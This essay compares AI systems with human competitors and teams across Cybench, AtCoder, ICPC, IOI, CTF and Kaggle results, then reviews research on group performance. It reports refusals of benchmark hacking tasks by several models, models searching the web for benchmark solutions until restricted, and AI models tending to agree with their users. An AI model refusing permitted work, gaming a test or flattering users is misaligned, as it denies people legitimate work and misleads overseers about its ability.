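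A direct comparison is possible with Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, who ran the models under the same conditions. Each had three runs at 39 of the tasks, or 117 in total, with a budget of $2.10 per run. These are the results from July 2026 for the models with that budget:

| Model | Success rate | Runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 |
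| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 117 |

The lower half of the table mostly reflects safety restrictions. Claude Fable 5 refused every run before using any tools, and a refusal counts as a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 runs and solved the other 11. Seven refusals account for essentially all of GPT-5.5's failures, so it solved nearly everything it attempted. Cybench is therefore close to useless for measuring further progress by the strongest models.

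The budget per run also affected the scores. DeepSeek v4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, would have solved 76.1% of the tasks with a budget of $0.80 per run instead of $2.10. GPT-5.5 cost $1.16 per solved task.

As with the old Kaggle competitions, some of these successes may rely on memorised solutions, since many of the tasks have had public solutions since 2024 or earlier. This was a minor concern in 2024, because nearly all the successful runs, except those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were on tasks published after the model's training data ended. Peters also caught models searching the web for solutions until he restricted their access. However, AISI found rapid improvement on its own CTF tasks. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, and AISI reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them.

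### A full score without a race

Even a score of 100% on Cybench would not show that an AI system is better than the best human teams. Every Cybench task has a first-solve time, which means at least one team solved it, so the teams' combined score is 100% by construction. On the 17 HackTheBox tasks, eight teams each scored 100%, so an AI system can at most match those teams' scores.

Speed would separate the two, but Cybench leaves it out of the score. An agent gets one point for the flag whether it takes two minutes or two days. Zhang and colleagues record the time an agent uses, but they limit its steps, and Kassianik and colleagues limit its spending. A model that solves the task with the first-solve time of 24 hours and 54 minutes has done what took the fastest team in a strong field more than a day, but the model may have needed ten minutes or, with a large enough budget, a week.

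A competition team also has to choose between dozens of tasks, divide them among its members and decide when to give up on one. Cybench gives an agent one task at a time, and Zhang and colleagues have checked that each can be solved. A high score is good evidence that an AI system has the technical skills these tasks require, including many that only strong teams could apply within a weekend. It provides very little evidence of how the system would do in a competition.

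CTF tasks are also small, typically involving a few files with tens or hundreds of lines of code, whereas real systems can have hundreds of thousands of files. AISI's cyber ranges are closer to a long team project. They are simulated networks that an agent has to attack in many connected steps. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 14 hours. In tests of models released up to February 2026, the best run completed 22 steps, which AISI equates to about six hours of expert work. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the whole range in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

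Those networks were small and undefended, and the agents started with access to them. The 14-hour figure is an estimate for one expert, so the ranges also lack a result from a human team.

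## How have AI systems done in live competitions, and are their rivals still unaided humans?

In a live competition, an AI system gets the same unpublished problems as its human rivals on the same day and must solve them within a time limit. Between 2025 and 2026, AI systems took first place in several elite programming contests. Over the same period, people in hacking and data-science competitions increasingly used AI, so a high rank there no longer shows how a system compares with unaided people.

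A system can take first place by outscoring the top human without beating the union score, which combines the best results of all the entrants. In contests with partial marks, the union score is the sum of the best human mark on each problem. The top human's score equals the union score if the contest has only one problem, or if the top human solved every problem that anyone solved.

### AtCoder's World Tour Finals

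AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, brings a small group of the world's best competitors together for its annual finals. In the heuristic division, they all work on one open-ended problem, and the program with the best result wins. In the algorithm division, they solve several mathematical problems with exact answers.

OpenAI entered a model in the heuristic division in 2025. It led for most of the ten hours but finished second, ahead of 11 human finalists and behind Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho and used to work for OpenAI. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025) gives the scores as about 1.81 trillion points for Dębiak and 1.65 trillion for the model, a margin of 9.5%. Accounts differ on how specialised the model was. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) describes it as specially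 adapted, whereas The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it did not train its systems for particular competitions.

OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division that year, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). In 2026 OpenAI won both divisions. The heuristic contest lasted two days, and the organisers chose a problem designed to help the humans. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the system's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. Submissions were closed from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), but a computer could have kept working overnight.

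In the algorithm division, OpenAI's system beat the union score by 8,300 points to 4,300. The system and 12 human finalists had seven hours for five problems. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists 900 points each for problems A and B, 1,500 for C, and 2,500 each for D and E. The system solved all five. The best human scored 4,300, and The Decoder reports that no human solved C or E. Since A, B and D add up to exactly 4,300, the best human must have solved all three, which makes the union score 4,300 as well.

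The system and the finalists had trouble with different problems. The system solved problems A, B and C quickly, but no finalist solved C. Problem D took the system about three hours and several failed attempts, but at least one finalist also solved it. The finalists may have preferred to spend their time on a problem worth 1,000 points more than C, so their results don't prove that C was too hard for them.

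Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the system had no internet access and used a model comparable to GPT-5.6. A small scaffold increased computation during the contest. That description fits almost any budget, so we can infer little from the result about how the system would do at the same cost as a finalist. OpenAI sponsored the event, although AtCoder ran the contest and set the rules.

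### ALE-Agent's win over 804 people

AtCoder's regular heuristic contests attract around a thousand programmers, including professionals from several industries. In December 2025, ALE-Agent, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, won one of these contests against 804 people. It had four hours to write a program that plans production in an imaginary factory, where some machines make apples and others make more machines.

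The organisers expected entrants to explore a wide range of overall plans first, then improve the promising ones. ALE-Agent rebuilt large parts of its plan while improving it, which made it less likely to get stuck on a mediocre one. The human runner-up used a similar approach. Hiroomi Nochide, who set the problem, thought people were still better at building the initial plan, but that the agent benefited from trying an overwhelming number of variations. It made 4,773 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, about one every three seconds, and the run cost about $1,300.

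Because the contest had one problem, ALE-Agent beat both the best entry and the union score. This was its first win in a series of these contests. Sakana AI calculates that the agent's overall results would place it 66th among active competitors. That rank is a better guide to the agent's ability than the win, which was the best of several results.

### The 2025 collegiate finals

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students share one computer and get credit for a problem only if their program passes every hidden test. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Google reasoning models achieve gold-level scores in ICPC coding contest* (2025) reports that 139 teams had five hours to solve 12 problems in the 2025 finals.

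OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems in the ICPC collegiate programming contest. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the last after nine submissions. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) says that the system had the same time limit as the students and that an official ICPC judge evaluated its submissions in parallel with theirs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems in a combined time of 677 minutes, which Google DeepMind (2025) says would have put it in second place.

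*Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals* reports that the best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11 of the 12 problems. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest*, notes that no human team solved the remaining one. The union score, which counts every problem solved by at least one human team, was therefore also 11. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, one more than either human score. Gemini solved 10, fewer than either, because it failed on two problems that students had solved, although it did solve the one that none of the 139 teams could.

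The human competitors were real teams, so this result is closer to a team baseline than the AtCoder result is. But each team's three members shared one computer, which limited how they could divide the work because only one of them could type and test code at a time. OpenAI's combination of models had no such restriction.

### The 2026 olympiads

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest in which school students compete individually. In 2024 OpenAI's system was at the 49th percentile. In 2025 it ranked sixth, behind five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* (2025).

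The first AI system known to have outscored every IOI contestant came from NVIDIA in August 2026. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report that it scored 535.4 out of 600, while the gold-medal threshold was 361.12. The top contestant, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, which Global Times confirms in *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). Zhong (2026) counts 375 contestants in *IOI 2026*.

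The system and the contestants had the same two five-hour sessions, with three problems in each, no internet access and at most 50 submissions per problem. Each problem has subtasks that earn partial marks. NVIDIA's system used its submissions in five rounds of ten:

1. It wrote up to 200 candidate programs for a problem, or 1,000 in the last round.
2. It chose ten to submit. In the first four rounds, it grouped similar programs and took one from each group. In the last, it ranked the programs by running them on test data that the model had helped to create.
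3. It used the marks from those submissions to guide the next round.

The system could therefore write up to 1,800 programs for each problem and submit the most promising 50. A student also gets 50 submissions but has to write every program by hand. The system also used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 chips at a time. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that the resources were not equal.

IOI staff did not supervise the run, and the score was not part of the official rankings. After the competition, Ficek and colleagues ran a simpler version of the procedure five times. The scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one run would have lost narrowly to Xu. The system was probably better than the best contestant on these problems, but its 37-point lead is smaller than the 50.8-point gap between the best and worst later runs.

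The published totals don't show whether it also beat the union score. It did only if the best human marks on each of the six problems add up to less than 535.4. Xu said his first day had not been ideal, so other contestants may well have outscored him on some of those problems. If every problem was completely solved by at least one of the 375 contestants, the union score was 600, and no system could have beaten it. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports a score of 600 for another AI system on the same problems, but not from a live run.

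The margin was narrower at that year's mathematics olympiad, where the system described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) took part officially and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. It solved four problems completely and earned one point on each of the other two. Finding the six proofs took 1,464 GPU-hours. Two programs it used to check its proofs had estimated a score of about 32. Unlike the IOI system, which could submit a program, see its marks and try again, a system that writes proofs has to choose which one to submit without seeing any marks.

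### Who the systems beat

The table compares the programming results with both bars.

| Contest | Human field | AI result | Best human result | Human union score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | 12 finalists | 1.65 trillion points | 1.81 trillion | Same as the best |
| ICPC finals, 2025 | 139 teams of three students | 12 problems (OpenAI), 10 (Google) | 11 | 11 |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, 2025 | 804 entrants | First place | Second place | Same as the best |
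| AtCoder heuristic final, 2026 | Invited finalists | First place | Second place | Same as the best |
| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | 12 finalists | 8,300 points | 4,300 | 4,300 |
| IOI, 2026 | 375 school students | 535.4 points | 498.27 | Unknown, at most 600 |

In five of the six contests, the union score was no higher than the best human score. Three of those five had only one problem, and in the other two the winner solved every problem that anyone solved. The union score matters more when a contest covers several specialities and no entrant has mastered them all, as in Epoch AI's FrontierMath competition.

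The fields differ in strength as well as size. AtCoder's 12 finalists are among the best in the world at this kind of programming, so they are a much stronger group than 375 school students. ALE-Agent's 804 rivals were simply the people who chose to enter. No field included a professional team with several computers and weeks to work on a problem. The results are strong evidence that AI can outperform the best individual programmers at well-defined problems over periods of hours to two days, if its developers can spend freely on computing power.

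### Hacking teams with AI

Hacking competitions have become harder to interpret because the human teams often include AI agents. Hack The Box, whose data earlier gave Petrov and Volkov their human times, held a competition called NeuroGrid in November 2025, where AI-augmented teams and human-only teams had the same 36 challenges. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports the company's figures:

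| | AI-augmented teams compared with human-only teams |
|---|---|
| Solve rate, whole field | 3.2 times as high |
| Solve rate, top 5% of teams | 1.69 times as high |
| Speed of the best teams | 3 to 4 times as fast |
| Most challenges solved by one team | 32, against 36 for a human-only team |

The advantage was smaller among the strongest teams, perhaps because AI adds less to what a skilled team can already do. But the teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and the human-only side may have had more casual entrants who solved very little. That would raise the ratio for the whole field without affecting the top 5% much.

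The human-only team that solved all 36 challenges also set the union score at 36, so no AI-augmented team could have beaten it. The best AI-augmented team solved four fewer. The result is almost a year old and compares unaided people with people using AI, so it doesn't show how an agent alone would do now.

At another competition, Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams had an account designated for an AI agent, as did 16 of the next 75 teams and 21 of those outside the top 100. Agents may have helped teams rank higher, but the best teams may also have been quicker to adopt them. Pogorelec notes that the company doesn't claim the agents caused the high ranks.

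The agent accounts made up 2.7% of all accounts but produced 4.2% of the submitted flags and 4.6% of the points. These figures probably understate the use of AI, since a player can ask an AI model for help and submit the flag from their own account.

In Hack The Box's competitions, half of all solves came within 13.8 hours of the start in 2026, compared with 26 hours in 2024, and the number of teams that solved every challenge rose from two to fifteen. The challenges, the entrants and their preparation changed too, so the data can't show how much of this was due to AI. Hack The Box also sells cybersecurity training, so it has a commercial interest in its chief executive's conclusion that human skill is becoming more important.

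### An agent-only scoreboard at a university

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) compared agents with people more directly in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. They organised a 24-hour capture-the-flag competition on a university campus, with 95 players and 17 new challenges worth 7,700 points in total. While the players competed, 12 combinations of agent and Claude model attempted the same challenges on a separate scoreboard.

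The best combination scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost $96.32 in model fees. It took about a fifth of the teams' cumulative running time. Since its score was the highest of 12, a developer who had to choose one combination in advance might have done worse.

Its rivals were mostly beginners. Of the 41 players in the study, 17 had never entered a CTF and only three rated as experts. The event was harder than a typical university CTF, but finishing second in it is a much weaker result than finishing second at a competition that attracts the world's strongest teams.

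These 41 players also had an AI assistant, yet the agent outscored nearly every team. Tang and colleagues analysed 2,299 chat messages and found that the players often held the assistant back by giving it poor instructions or too little context. Many teams started by working alongside the AI but handed it entire challenges as the pressure grew. Experts did this more successfully than novices, who sometimes kept asking for new answers until one looked right.

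Some challenges that were hard for people were easy for the agents, and vice versa. A team that combined people and agents well could therefore solve more than either could alone, but the players' results show that having an AI assistant isn't enough.

### What a CTF scoreboard now measures

Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, argue that organizers must decide what a competition is for before they can decide whether to allow AI. An agent is a legitimate tool if the aim is to find the fastest way to a flag, but if the aim is to develop or certify human skill, a flag found by an agent shows very little about the person who submitted it.

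They give several examples of how far AI use had gone by early 2026:

- At a major European competition in October 2025, at least one team reportedly spent about $8,000 on AI models.
- At the 2026 DiceCTF, teams were first to solve several medium-difficulty challenges and credited their AI agents.
- At Insomni'hack, the top team solved 27 of 30 challenges with AI. The other three involved about eight gigabytes of data that the organisers had to hand out physically, a video game on a physical console, and persuading the organisers in person.
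- After the organisers of a beginners' competition said they didn't need an AI policy, Macaulay and colleagues built an agent that solved twenty of its challenges in less than ten minutes.

These are selected cases, some of them second-hand, and the study's three interviews can't establish how common AI use is across the sport. Macaulay and colleagues also say that AI models still can't solve advanced cryptography challenges because they can't produce original mathematics. The challenges may well have been too hard for the agents they observed, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with the recent FrontierMath results.

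The examples show that first-solve times from recent competitions don't reliably measure how long humans take. If an agent finds the flag in five minutes, the first-solve time is five minutes, even if the fastest unaided team would have taken two hours. A benchmark like Cybench that used first-solve times from 2026 competitions would partly compare AI systems with other AI systems.

Macaulay and colleagues recommend separate divisions for different levels of AI use, challenges that are harder to automate, and a code of conduct. They also suggest using activity logs to investigate suspicious results, though they consider the methods immature. Separate divisions would also help researchers, provided someone enforces the rules in the division without AI.

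### Ten minutes against ten days

*AgentDS* is a data-science competition that let people use any AI tools they liked. Luo, Du and colleagues (2026, *AgentDS Technical Report*) gave 29 teams (80 people) ten days in October 2025 to work on 17 challenges from six industries, including predicting insurance fraud and the shelf life of food. The researchers generated the data artificially so that standard methods would do poorly without knowledge of the industry.

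After the competition, Luo and colleagues calculated where AI systems working alone would have ranked. Three coding agents would have come 9th, 10th and 11th. GPT-5.5, which wrote one program per challenge without a chance to revise it, would have come 11th, and the much older GPT-4o 14th. They conclude that human expertise remains essential and that people working with AI outperform either alone.

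The comparison can't support such a broad conclusion. The agents had ten minutes per challenge, while the teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions. An agent that ranks 9th after ten minutes might rank much higher after a day. The AI systems did have an advantage in that several of the models came out after the competition. Every team was also free to use AI, so there was no unaided group to show whether people did better with it.

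The scoring rule makes the ranks even harder to interpret. If n teams submit a solution to a challenge, the one in place r receives:

score = (n + 1 − r) / n

In each challenge, the winner gets 1, the last team gets 1/n, and a team that doesn't submit gets 0. Luo and colleagues average these scores within each industry and then across all six. A team that won every challenge in one industry and skipped the other five would score about 0.167, more than the median team's 0.156. Many teams probably skipped much of the competition, so an AI system that entered everything could beat them just by entering more challenges. The comparison with the best teams is more informative, but it shows only what an agent could do in ten minutes.

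### Kaggle after ChatGPT

Kaggle entrants have had access to ChatGPT since late 2022, and Kaggle does not ban AI assistance. CoMind's competitors in the eight live competitions it entered in 2025 could therefore use similar models. Its high average rank is more impressive if many of them used AI well, but the leaderboards don't show who did.

People have also won competitions by directing agents. In NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* (2026), Chris Deotte describes how he won a March 2026 competition on predicting which telephone customers would leave. He guided GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 through steps that Kaggle experts had developed. The agents wrote more than 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments, and his final entry combined 150 of the resulting models. The win shows how much work one person can now put behind a single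 entry, although this was only a practice competition and NVIDIA sells the chips that such experiments run on.

*Stranded Credentials* (Yao, 2026) tested whether past success still predicted who did well in Kaggle competitions after ChatGPT's release, as it might not if AI could do all the work. The study covered 444,698 participations by 197,561 people in 214 competitions between 2018 and 2025. Before ChatGPT, an entrant with one medal from the past year finished about 10 to 12 percentile points higher than an entrant with none. Medals this recent kept most of their predictive value after the release. Older medals predicted very little in either period.

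So the leaderboards still distinguish stronger entrants from weaker ones. But a medal could now reflect skill at directing AI as much as skill at building models, and Yao can't separate the two because he never observes the same entrants without AI. He also measures performance by percentile, which wouldn't show an improvement across the whole field. If AI made everyone's predictions equally more accurate, every entrant would keep the same percentile, but a bronze medal, including one earned by an AI system, would require a better model in 2025 than in 2019.

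### Old leaderboards or live ones?

A leaderboard from before ChatGPT is useful because the people on it competed without modern AI. It's also easy to reuse, as MLE-bench shows. But an AI system may have learned the solutions, or may use methods that its human rivals didn't have.

*How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) tested an AI system on three IOI tasks, from 2022, 2024 and 2025. The system's score fell with each newer task, while the average human score barely changed. This would be expected if the system had seen more discussion of the older tasks in training, but with only three tasks, the newer ones may just have been of a kind that is harder for AI. The system also had one submission and no feedback, whereas the contestants could combine their best marks from many submissions.

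Old leaderboards can also come from a type of contest that has largely disappeared. Yao counts 26 medal competitions in 2016 in which entrants uploaded predictions, and none in which Kaggle ran their code on hidden data. By 2024, there were three competitions with uploaded predictions and 24 in which Kaggle ran the code. MLE-bench agents submit predictions, as entrants did in the older type.

Live competitions avoid the problems of leaked solutions and outdated tools, but human entrants in open online events now use an unknown amount of AI. Beating them is harder than beating unaided humans, and arguably a more useful test, since an employer in 2026 will usually choose between an AI system and people who also have AI. However, the result doesn't show how much the people themselves contributed.

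The best remaining evidence for comparing AI with unaided people comes from contests where organisers control the computers. IOI contestants have no internet access and the problems are new, so the 2026 result is a cleaner comparison than any recent rank on Kaggle or in an open CTF, despite the unequal computing power. But it covers school students who each work alone for ten hours. Supervising a hundred professionals who work together for a year would be much harder, especially if they need the internet.

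## When does an organised group do better than its best member?

People who work together can solve problems that none of them would have solved alone, because they can divide the work, catch each other's mistakes and combine what they know. A chemist may know that a new factory will produce a certain by-product, and a lawyer may know that storing it requires a licence. Working alone, neither would notice that the factory needs a licence, so a list of all the problems they found separately would not include it.

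Cooperation also takes time and can make the work worse. Members wait for each other, argue, and sometimes go along with a confident colleague who is wrong. The psychologist Ivan Steiner, in his 1972 book *Group Process and Productivity*, called the resulting shortfall process loss:

actual performance = potential performance − process loss

Potential performance is what the members' abilities would allow if cooperation cost nothing.

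Meetings alone can cancel out the benefit of extra people. Suppose everyone in an office works 40 hours a week, and every pair of colleagues needs to talk for one hour a week. An office of n people then has n × (40 − (n − 1)) hours a week left for other work. That is 310 hours for ten people and 420 for twenty, but only 330 for thirty and none for forty-one. A hundred people can still work together if they form ten teams of ten and teams communicate only through their leaders. They then have 3,010 hours left, about as many as 75 people who never talk to anyone. This works only if the job splits into ten largely independent parts.

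*Fluency Flexibility and Originality as a Function of Group Size* (2023) describes a 1958 experiment by Taylor, Berry and Block in which people produced more ideas in groups but more unrepeated ideas when working alone. The experimenters concluded that a group may channel its members' thinking in similar directions.

### Steiner's types of task

Steiner also classified tasks by how the members' contributions combine, which determines whether a group can be expected to beat its best member.

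| Type of task | What determines the result | Example | Group compared with its best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum of everyone's work | Clearing snow from a street | Much better |
| Disjunctive | One member's answer, which the group adopts | A logic puzzle with one solution | Equal at most, and worse if the group picks the wrong answer |
| Conjunctive | The weakest member | Climbing a mountain roped together | Worse |
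| Compensatory | The average of everyone's judgements | Guessing the weight of an ox | Sometimes better |

If four people can clear 2, 4, 6 and 8 metres of street an hour, together they can clear 20, two and a half times as much as the fastest of them. If they can climb 2, 4, 6 and 8 metres a minute and are roped together, the group climbs at 2. If they guess that a 500-kilogram ox weighs 420, 470, 520 and 610 kilograms, their average is 505, which is closer than any of the four guesses. The average would have been much worse if all four had guessed too high.

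Steiner also classified tasks by whether they can be divided. A capture-the-flag competition with dozens of challenges is largely additive for a team that divides them among its members, but each challenge is closer to disjunctive. A team can therefore score far more than its best member would alone without being much better than that member at any one challenge.

### Groups that beat their best member

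A puzzle with one solution looks disjunctive (the group succeeds if any member does), so a group should at best match its strongest member. Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006), in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, tested this with puzzles in which ten letters stand for ten numbers in an unknown order. On each trial, solvers proposed an equation in letters and received the answer in letters. They then proposed a hypothesis about the code and learned whether it was correct.

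A good equation reveals much more of the code than adding two letters usually does. If the letters stand for the numbers 0 to 9, for example, all ten add up to 45 whatever the code is, so an answer of "DG" means that D is 4 and G is 5.

Groups of three, four and five used more complex equations and needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working alone. All three group sizes needed about the same number of trials, so a fourth or fifth member added nothing measurable. Pairs did worse than the larger groups and, according to Scientific American, no better than two people working separately. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, also found that groups of three beat the best of three individuals on arithmetic puzzles in which letters replace the digits.

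In ScienceBlog's *Groups perform better than the best individuals at solving complex problems*, Laughlin attributes the groups' advantage to members working together to generate and adopt correct answers and reject wrong ones. The puzzles make this easy because anyone who spots a contradiction can prove it to the others. The puzzles also take several steps, so one member can catch an error before the group builds on it, and in that sense the task isn't purely disjunctive.

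The experiment counted trials, which favours groups that talk for a long time before each one. It also used a single type of puzzle. The Psychologist quotes the researchers calling for further studies on whether three people are enough for other problems.

Exams seem to give an even stronger result. In a study that Michaelsen and colleagues reported in 1989, students took course tests alone and then immediately retook them in groups. Of 222 groups, 215 scored higher than their best member had alone. But a group can do this by taking different answers from different people. In the earlier example of five true-or-false questions, Ana knew three answers and Carla knew one that Ana didn't. If Carla can persuade the others, the group gets four right and beats Ana, but it hasn't done better than the union of its members' separate answers, because it hasn't correctly answered any question that they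 had all got wrong.

Groups may also gain from breaking a problem down. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes an experiment in which some groups learned to split a numerical estimate into smaller questions and calculate the answer from the parts. Their errors were about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than those of groups that only shared their initial estimates. People who used the method on their own did not get the same benefit.

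### Are some groups generally more intelligent?

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for a group equivalent of general intelligence in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). They randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups. In one study, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours. The other study had 152 groups of two to five people. According to Harvard Kennedy School, the tasks included puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming.

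Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the others. A single number, c, summarised this tendency. A group's c was not strongly correlated with the average intelligence of its members or with that of its most intelligent member. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading other people's emotions and took more equal turns in conversation. Groups with more women also scored higher.

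Other researchers have disputed most of this. In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies with 312 people, in which individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-analysed earlier data and questioned whether a general factor exists at all. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues pooled 22 studies covering more than 5,000 people and again found a general factor. They concluded that how a group works together matters more than its members' skill. With that much data, the factor is hard to dismiss as a chance result, but the role of individual ability is still unsettled.

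Because c compares groups with other groups, it can't show whether a group beats its best member. But it matters for building a team baseline. If Woolley and colleagues are right, five top experts who have never met could be a much weaker team than their individual scores suggest, and an AI system that beat them would not have beaten the best team those experts could form.

### Kasparov versus the World

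In June 1999, Garry Kasparov, the world's highest-rated chess player, began an online game against the World Team, which anyone could join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Kasparov had 12 hours for each move. Four young players then had 12 hours to recommend a reply, and the public had 18 hours to discuss it and vote. The World Team played the move with the most votes, even if it got well under half.

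The organisers had good reason to add the advisers and a discussion forum, because Anatoly Karpov, another former world champion, had easily beaten an online crowd in 1996.

The World Team played much better than that. One of the advisers, 15-year-old Irina Krush, found a tenth move that nobody had played in a recorded game. She also kept a public tree of analysed variations so that people didn't duplicate each other's work. Much stronger players began to send her their ideas. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

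Computer analysis later proved that the position after 50 moves was a draw with best play. On move 54, Krush and others on the forum recommended advancing a pawn, which lost by force. The other three advisers had suggested two different queen moves, either of which would have kept the draw, but the voters chose the pawn move. On move 58, Krush's email to the organisers arrived late and the voters picked the weaker of two moves, although by then both were losing. Kasparov won after 62 moves, played over four months.

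Thousands of people can divide the analysis of a chess position among themselves, but they still have to agree on one plan. A single bad choice was enough for the World Team to lose a game it had held for 50 moves. Three of the four advisers had found a way to draw on move 54, but the group followed someone who had usually been right and was wrong this time.

Kasparov's game against the World Team shows that organisation can help even when the final decision can't be divided among members, since the crowd used a tree of shared analysis to reach a drawn endgame against the best player in the world. But the benefit can be small, as 50,000 people with chess software still lost to one man. This was also a single game, and no strong member of the World Team played Kasparov alone under the same conditions. Kasparov wasn't entirely alone either, since he read the forum during the game and sometimes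 consulted two other players.

### A colleague or an AI model

In the field experiment *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) measured how much a single colleague adds to ordinary professional work. In a one-day online workshop in 2024, 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed ideas for products, packaging or marketing that their business units needed.

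The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, as early-stage teams at the company usually do. Experts rated the quality of each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who had produced it or how.

| Who did the work | Proposals | Average quality, in standard deviations above people alone without AI | Share in the top 10% of all proposals |
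|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| A pair without AI | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| A pair with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

Working with a colleague improved the average proposal by about 6%, and working with an AI model improved it by almost 10%. Dell'Acqua and colleagues treat one person with AI as comparable to a pair without it, which seems right given the margins of error. Only pairs with AI produced significantly more top proposals than people working alone without it.

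However, the experiment compared pairs with the average individual, not with the better of two. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two separate proposals would score on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, more than twice the 0.24 that pairs achieved. Some of that advantage would be luck in the ratings. If luck accounted for half the variation, the higher-rated proposal's true quality would be about 0.28 standard deviations above the mean, roughly the same gain as from working in a pair. So the company might have done just as well by having the two employees work separately and picking the better proposal, if its managers could tell which was better.

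Pairs without AI seem to have been good at judging their own work. Participants first wrote down five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for people and pairs who used AI. The researchers suggest that AI models tend to agree with their users, whereas a human colleague is more likely to object.

The model in the experiment is more than two years old, so a newer one might help more. The gap between individuals and pairs is a better guide to the present, but the pairs were near-strangers who spent a day on the first stage of product development. The experiment did not test what Procter & Gamble's roughly 7,000 research and development staff can do together over several years.

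### Doctors who never met

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, studied larger groups whose members never talked to each other. The study used 2,133 written patient descriptions from an online platform where physicians had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses. Five AI models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, also gave up to five diagnoses for each patient.

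A computer program then combined the separate lists. A diagnosis got one point for being first on a list, half a point for being second, a third of a point for being third, and so on. The program multiplied these points by a weight that reflected how accurate the list's source was on other cases. Suppose three equally weighted physicians each put a different disease first, but all put a blood clot in the lung second. The clot gets 1.5 points and each first choice gets 1, so the group's top diagnosis is one that no physician put first.

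Accuracy rose as the program included more physicians, though each additional one helped less. Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and the five models together outscored 85% of physicians. Adding physicians to the models still improved accuracy. Replacing one physician in a group with one of the two best models also helped.

Mixed groups did well because people and models made different mistakes. Depending on the model, its list omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual physician had included it. Models have improved a lot since then and probably leave physicians fewer errors to correct, so the measured benefit is likely out of date.

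These groups had no process loss because their members didn't have to persuade each other. When physicians use a model themselves, much of the benefit can disappear. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked on similar written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) warns that a physician's review may sometimes make a diagnosis less accurate, partly because clinicians are not always good at judging when to trust a model.

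The physicians in the trial had an excellent source of answers but made little use of it, and the World Team had the drawing move but didn't play it. Both groups needed a better way to recognise the right answer, not more knowledge.

### Where an institution is hard to beat

A team or an institution is a much higher bar than an individual when a job is too big for one person and splits into parts that people can do at the same time. In a drug trial at fifty hospitals, for example, even the best doctor in the world could not examine all the patients alone, and the work at one hospital hardly depends on the work at another. Because the hospitals need little coordination, process loss grows slowly, and fifty of them can do close to fifty times the work of one.

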